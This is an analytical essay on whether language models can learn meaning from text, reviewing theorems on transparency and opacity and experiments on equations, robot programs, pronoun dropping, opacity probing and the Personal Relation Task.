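Opacity does rule out strong transparency, however, and *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* proves this for compositional languages. Suppose English were strongly transparent and "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same value on their own. Both names would keep that value after "Lois believes that", and the rest of the sentence would keep its value too. By compositionality, "Lois believes that Superman flies" and "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies" would then have the same value, but they don't. The proof assumes that a name's value on its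 own is its extension. One could reject that assumption and give the two names different intensions in every context, as Carnap's approach allows.

These results don't show that English cannot be learned from assertions. The positive theorem covers only strongly transparent languages, but lacking strong transparency isn't enough to make the negative theorem apply. A class that contains just one language is emulatable if a program can compute the values of that language's expressions, because those values can be built into the emulator. Merrill and colleagues sketched an English version of their argument, with texts such as "There is a number. Five is less than it." They expect natural language to be harder to learn than code, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural language.

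English also depends on circumstances outside the text. In L_m, a program's text and the value of m together fix everything, while the reference of "the dog" depends on which dogs are around. Cheng and Cotterell calculated how much a listener loses by having only the speaker's words. Let M be what the speaker means, U the words, and C the context, meaning everything else that speaker and listener share. The listener's uncertainty about M has two parts:

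H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side, H(M | U), is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows only the words. H(M | U, C) is the part that would remain if the listener also knew the context, and I(M; C | U) is the part that the context would remove. The greater the total uncertainty, the lower the ceiling on how often such a listener can guess right.

Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns. If "Have gum?" is about the listener half the time and about somebody else the other half, nobody who has only those words can guess right more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell used about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, a fifth of which were missing a pronoun. They calculated that no method could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 93% of the lines. Using the pronoun when it was present and guessing "I" otherwise was right 85% of the time.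 Classifiers that used the internal states of six models did not do much better.

This limit applies only to single utterances. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model that reads a whole script has some of the information their listener lacks.

### One author with doubts, or many authors

Merrill and colleagues also extended their framework to possible worlds. In this version, all the text comes from one author, who is unsure which of several worlds is the actual one. The new oracle returns yes if two sentences have the same truth value in all of these worlds. Their proof is meant to show that this happens exactly when the sentences have the same modal value, which is 1 for a sentence true in every world and 0 for any other. They concluded that both theorems also hold in this setting.

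The proof contains a mistake. Suppose there are two worlds, and Rex has a heart but no kidneys in one, and kidneys but no heart in the other. Neither "Rex has a heart" nor "Rex has kidneys" is true in both worlds, so both have the modal value 0. But the sentences have different truth values in each world, so the oracle returns no.

We can repair the result by requiring the learner to preserve intensions. The oracle returns yes exactly when two sentences have the same truth value in every world, which means they have the same intension. If the value of a sentence is its intension, the oracle again tests whether two values are equal, and both theorems carry over. A learner could then sort the expressions of a strongly transparent language into groups with the same intension, though it still could not tell which intension each group has. Carnap's sentences with N had the same limitation, since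 they showed that H and F differ in intension but not which of them means "human".

In a second version, the text comes from many authors, each with firm beliefs about the world, and the oracle returns yes if at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. Suppose the authors are Ivo and Petra. Both deny that Rex is a cat, and Ivo also denies that Rex is a wolf. If the learner asks about "Rex is a cat" and "Rex is a wolf", the oracle returns yes because Ivo rejects both sentences. It would return yes whether or not Petra believes that Rex is a wolf, so the learner can't tell from this answer whether anyone believes it.

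Merrill and colleagues concluded that emulation is not well defined in this case, and they suggested that the case may be a natural model of training text, which comes from many sources that disagree. Their conclusion holds for a language with just the first two sentences, but not for richer languages in general. If the language also has a sentence that both authors accept, such as "Rex is Rex", the learner can ask the oracle about that sentence and "Rex is a wolf". The oracle returns yes only if Petra believes that Rex is a wolf.

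### Models trained on equations

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested neural networks that read text, rather than a perfect learner with an oracle. It used an invented, strongly transparent language with T for true, F for false, "and", "or", "not" and brackets. The training text consisted of 819.2 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No equation had a bare T or F on one side, so the text never stated outright that a formula was true. The two models had about 87 million parameters each. One was designed like GPT-2, which predicts the next symbol, and the other like RoBERTa, which fills in hidden symbols.

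To test a model, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether two new formulas were equal, using only the model's internal representations of them. With the GPT-2 design, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time, and 100% when it could attend to selected positions in a formula. With the RoBERTa design, the corresponding figures were 50.1% and 63.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

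They then changed what the formulas meant without changing the grammar. In the new language, "not T" turns every T in the formula next to it into F. For example, "(not T) or (T or F)" is ordinarily true because "T or F" is true, but here the T in "T or F" counts as F, so the whole formula is false. With the GPT-2 design, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. The more flexible classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 82.5% over five runs, one of which failed completely. With the RoBERTa design, accuracy was no better than guessing.

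The drop fits the idea that context-dependent values are harder to learn, but it does not follow from the negative theorem. Nobody has proved that this second language is impossible to learn from equations, and the model with the GPT-2 design still did far better than chance.

A model has to learn from the text what "=" means, a difficulty that Merrill and colleagues' theory leaves out because its learner understands the oracle's answers from the start. When the researchers trained the GPT-2 design only on equations between different formulas, the classifier was right 50.5% of the time. Adding trivial equations, with the same formula on both sides, raised this to 92.7%, and including every equation in reverse as well raised it to 98.8%. People rarely write sentences like "Corgis are corgis", so ordinary text lacks much of this help.

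Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used text closer to code with tests. They trained a model on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program runs. The model learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples. They then trained classifiers on the model's internal state to read the robot's position and direction midway through a program. The training text never showed these intermediate positions.

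A classifier might have worked out the positions itself from a record of the commands. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained new classifiers to find the positions the robot would have reached if the commands had other meanings. For one type of classifier, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.7% when "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and to 66.7% when every command got a different meaning. If the model had stored only a list of commands, the new classifiers should have done equally well, so the model seems to have learned something about what the commands do. Jin and Rinard point out that their setting does not meet the assumptions of Merrill and colleagues' negative theorem.

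Even here, the text fixes the meaning of "turn right" only relative to the symbols for the grid. If we read every grid as its mirror image and swap "turn left" with "turn right", all the examples are still correct.

### Wanting to meet the first person in space

The 2022 researchers also looked for opacity in two models trained on natural language, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. They made pairs of sentences in which a name in one sentence replaces a description in the other:

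- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos". The researchers labelled such pairs equivalent.
- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". They labelled these not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.

A classifier using the models' representations told equivalent pairs of sentences from non-equivalent ones 100% of the time, but it could do this by noticing verbs such as "wants". The researchers then joined the sentences, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one half, so the classifier had to work out whether the change came after "speaks" or after "wants". Its accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, about the same as guessing. It judged most pairs equivalent, and with GPT-2 it recognised only 15.5% of the non-equivalent pairs.

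Further training of the models themselves raised accuracy to nearly 100%, but this took more than 10,000 examples. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have found some other shortcut.

The researchers took the original result as a sign that the models did not represent opacity, but their own experiment with equations gives a reason for caution, because it shows that a classifier can miss what a model has learned. For the RoBERTa design, the classifier did little better than chance in the transparent language, but the model got 95.4% right when it had to fill in a missing T or F in an equation.

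The labels are also open to question. "She wants to meet the first person in space" has a relational reading, on which it is about Gagarin himself, however she thinks of him, and so is equivalent to "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". The researchers acknowledge that people without training would probably call such pairs equivalent too. Both models are also several years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

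### Finding a person and writing a formula

The values of expressions also depend on the surrounding text in the Personal Relation Task. In this experiment by Evelo and colleagues, people did better at naming a person and models did better at writing a formula such as friend(parent(amber)). In one small sample list of relations, Christina is both Amber's friend and Bryan's enemy, so "Amber's friend" and "Bryan's enemy" have the same extension, but they might not with a different list.

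Evelo and colleagues varied the kind of answer, the number of relations in a phrase (from two to five), and the word order ("Amber's parent's friend" or "the friend of the parent of Amber"). In half the questions, arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations in the answers. Each prompt included a worked example.

Five models each answered 1,280 questions. GPT-4.1 did best, with 94.5% right overall, followed by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (91.5%), o3-mini (91.4%), Qwen2.5-32B (82.8%) and Llama 3.3 70B (76.8%). These are the average scores for each kind of answer:

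| Answer | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, two to five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, with names | 84.4% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Formula, with names | 89.1% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Person, with letters | 81.3% | 84.0% | 66.1% |
| Formula, with letters | 53.1% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Evelo and colleagues attribute the overall contrast to how people and models learn language. People use phrases to pick out things in the world. They work out the structure of "Amber's parent's friend" without noticing, and have trouble only when they must write it down in an unfamiliar notation. Models learn from text and are good at translation, which is much like turning a phrase into a formula. On this view, they find it harder to identify the right person because their training did not connect words with things.

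The table supports only part of this explanation. When the answers used names, people and models both did slightly better on formulas than on persons. The contrast between people and models comes almost entirely from the questions with letters, where people struggled to write formulas and models struggled to find the person. The answer format may also explain part of the human result, since people picked persons from a menu but had to type formulas.

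The models' difficulty looks more like trouble with long chains of steps. To find the person behind a letter, a model must look up one relation after another in the list, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The models' average on these questions fell from 84.0% with two relations to 55.8% with five. The DeepSeek model is Qwen2.5-32B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. With five relations, it found the right letter 77.5% of the time, compared with 25% for Qwen. The extra training did not put the model in contact with people or things, so a lack of such contact is a poor explanation of most of Qwen's errors. Evelo and colleagues likewise conclude from these two models that developers can address the weakness.

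Even the extensional answer is a string, such as "Felicia" or "q", and a model can find it by following the equations in the prompt. Evelo and colleagues suggest that a future version of the test could show the people in pictures and ask the model to point to the right one.
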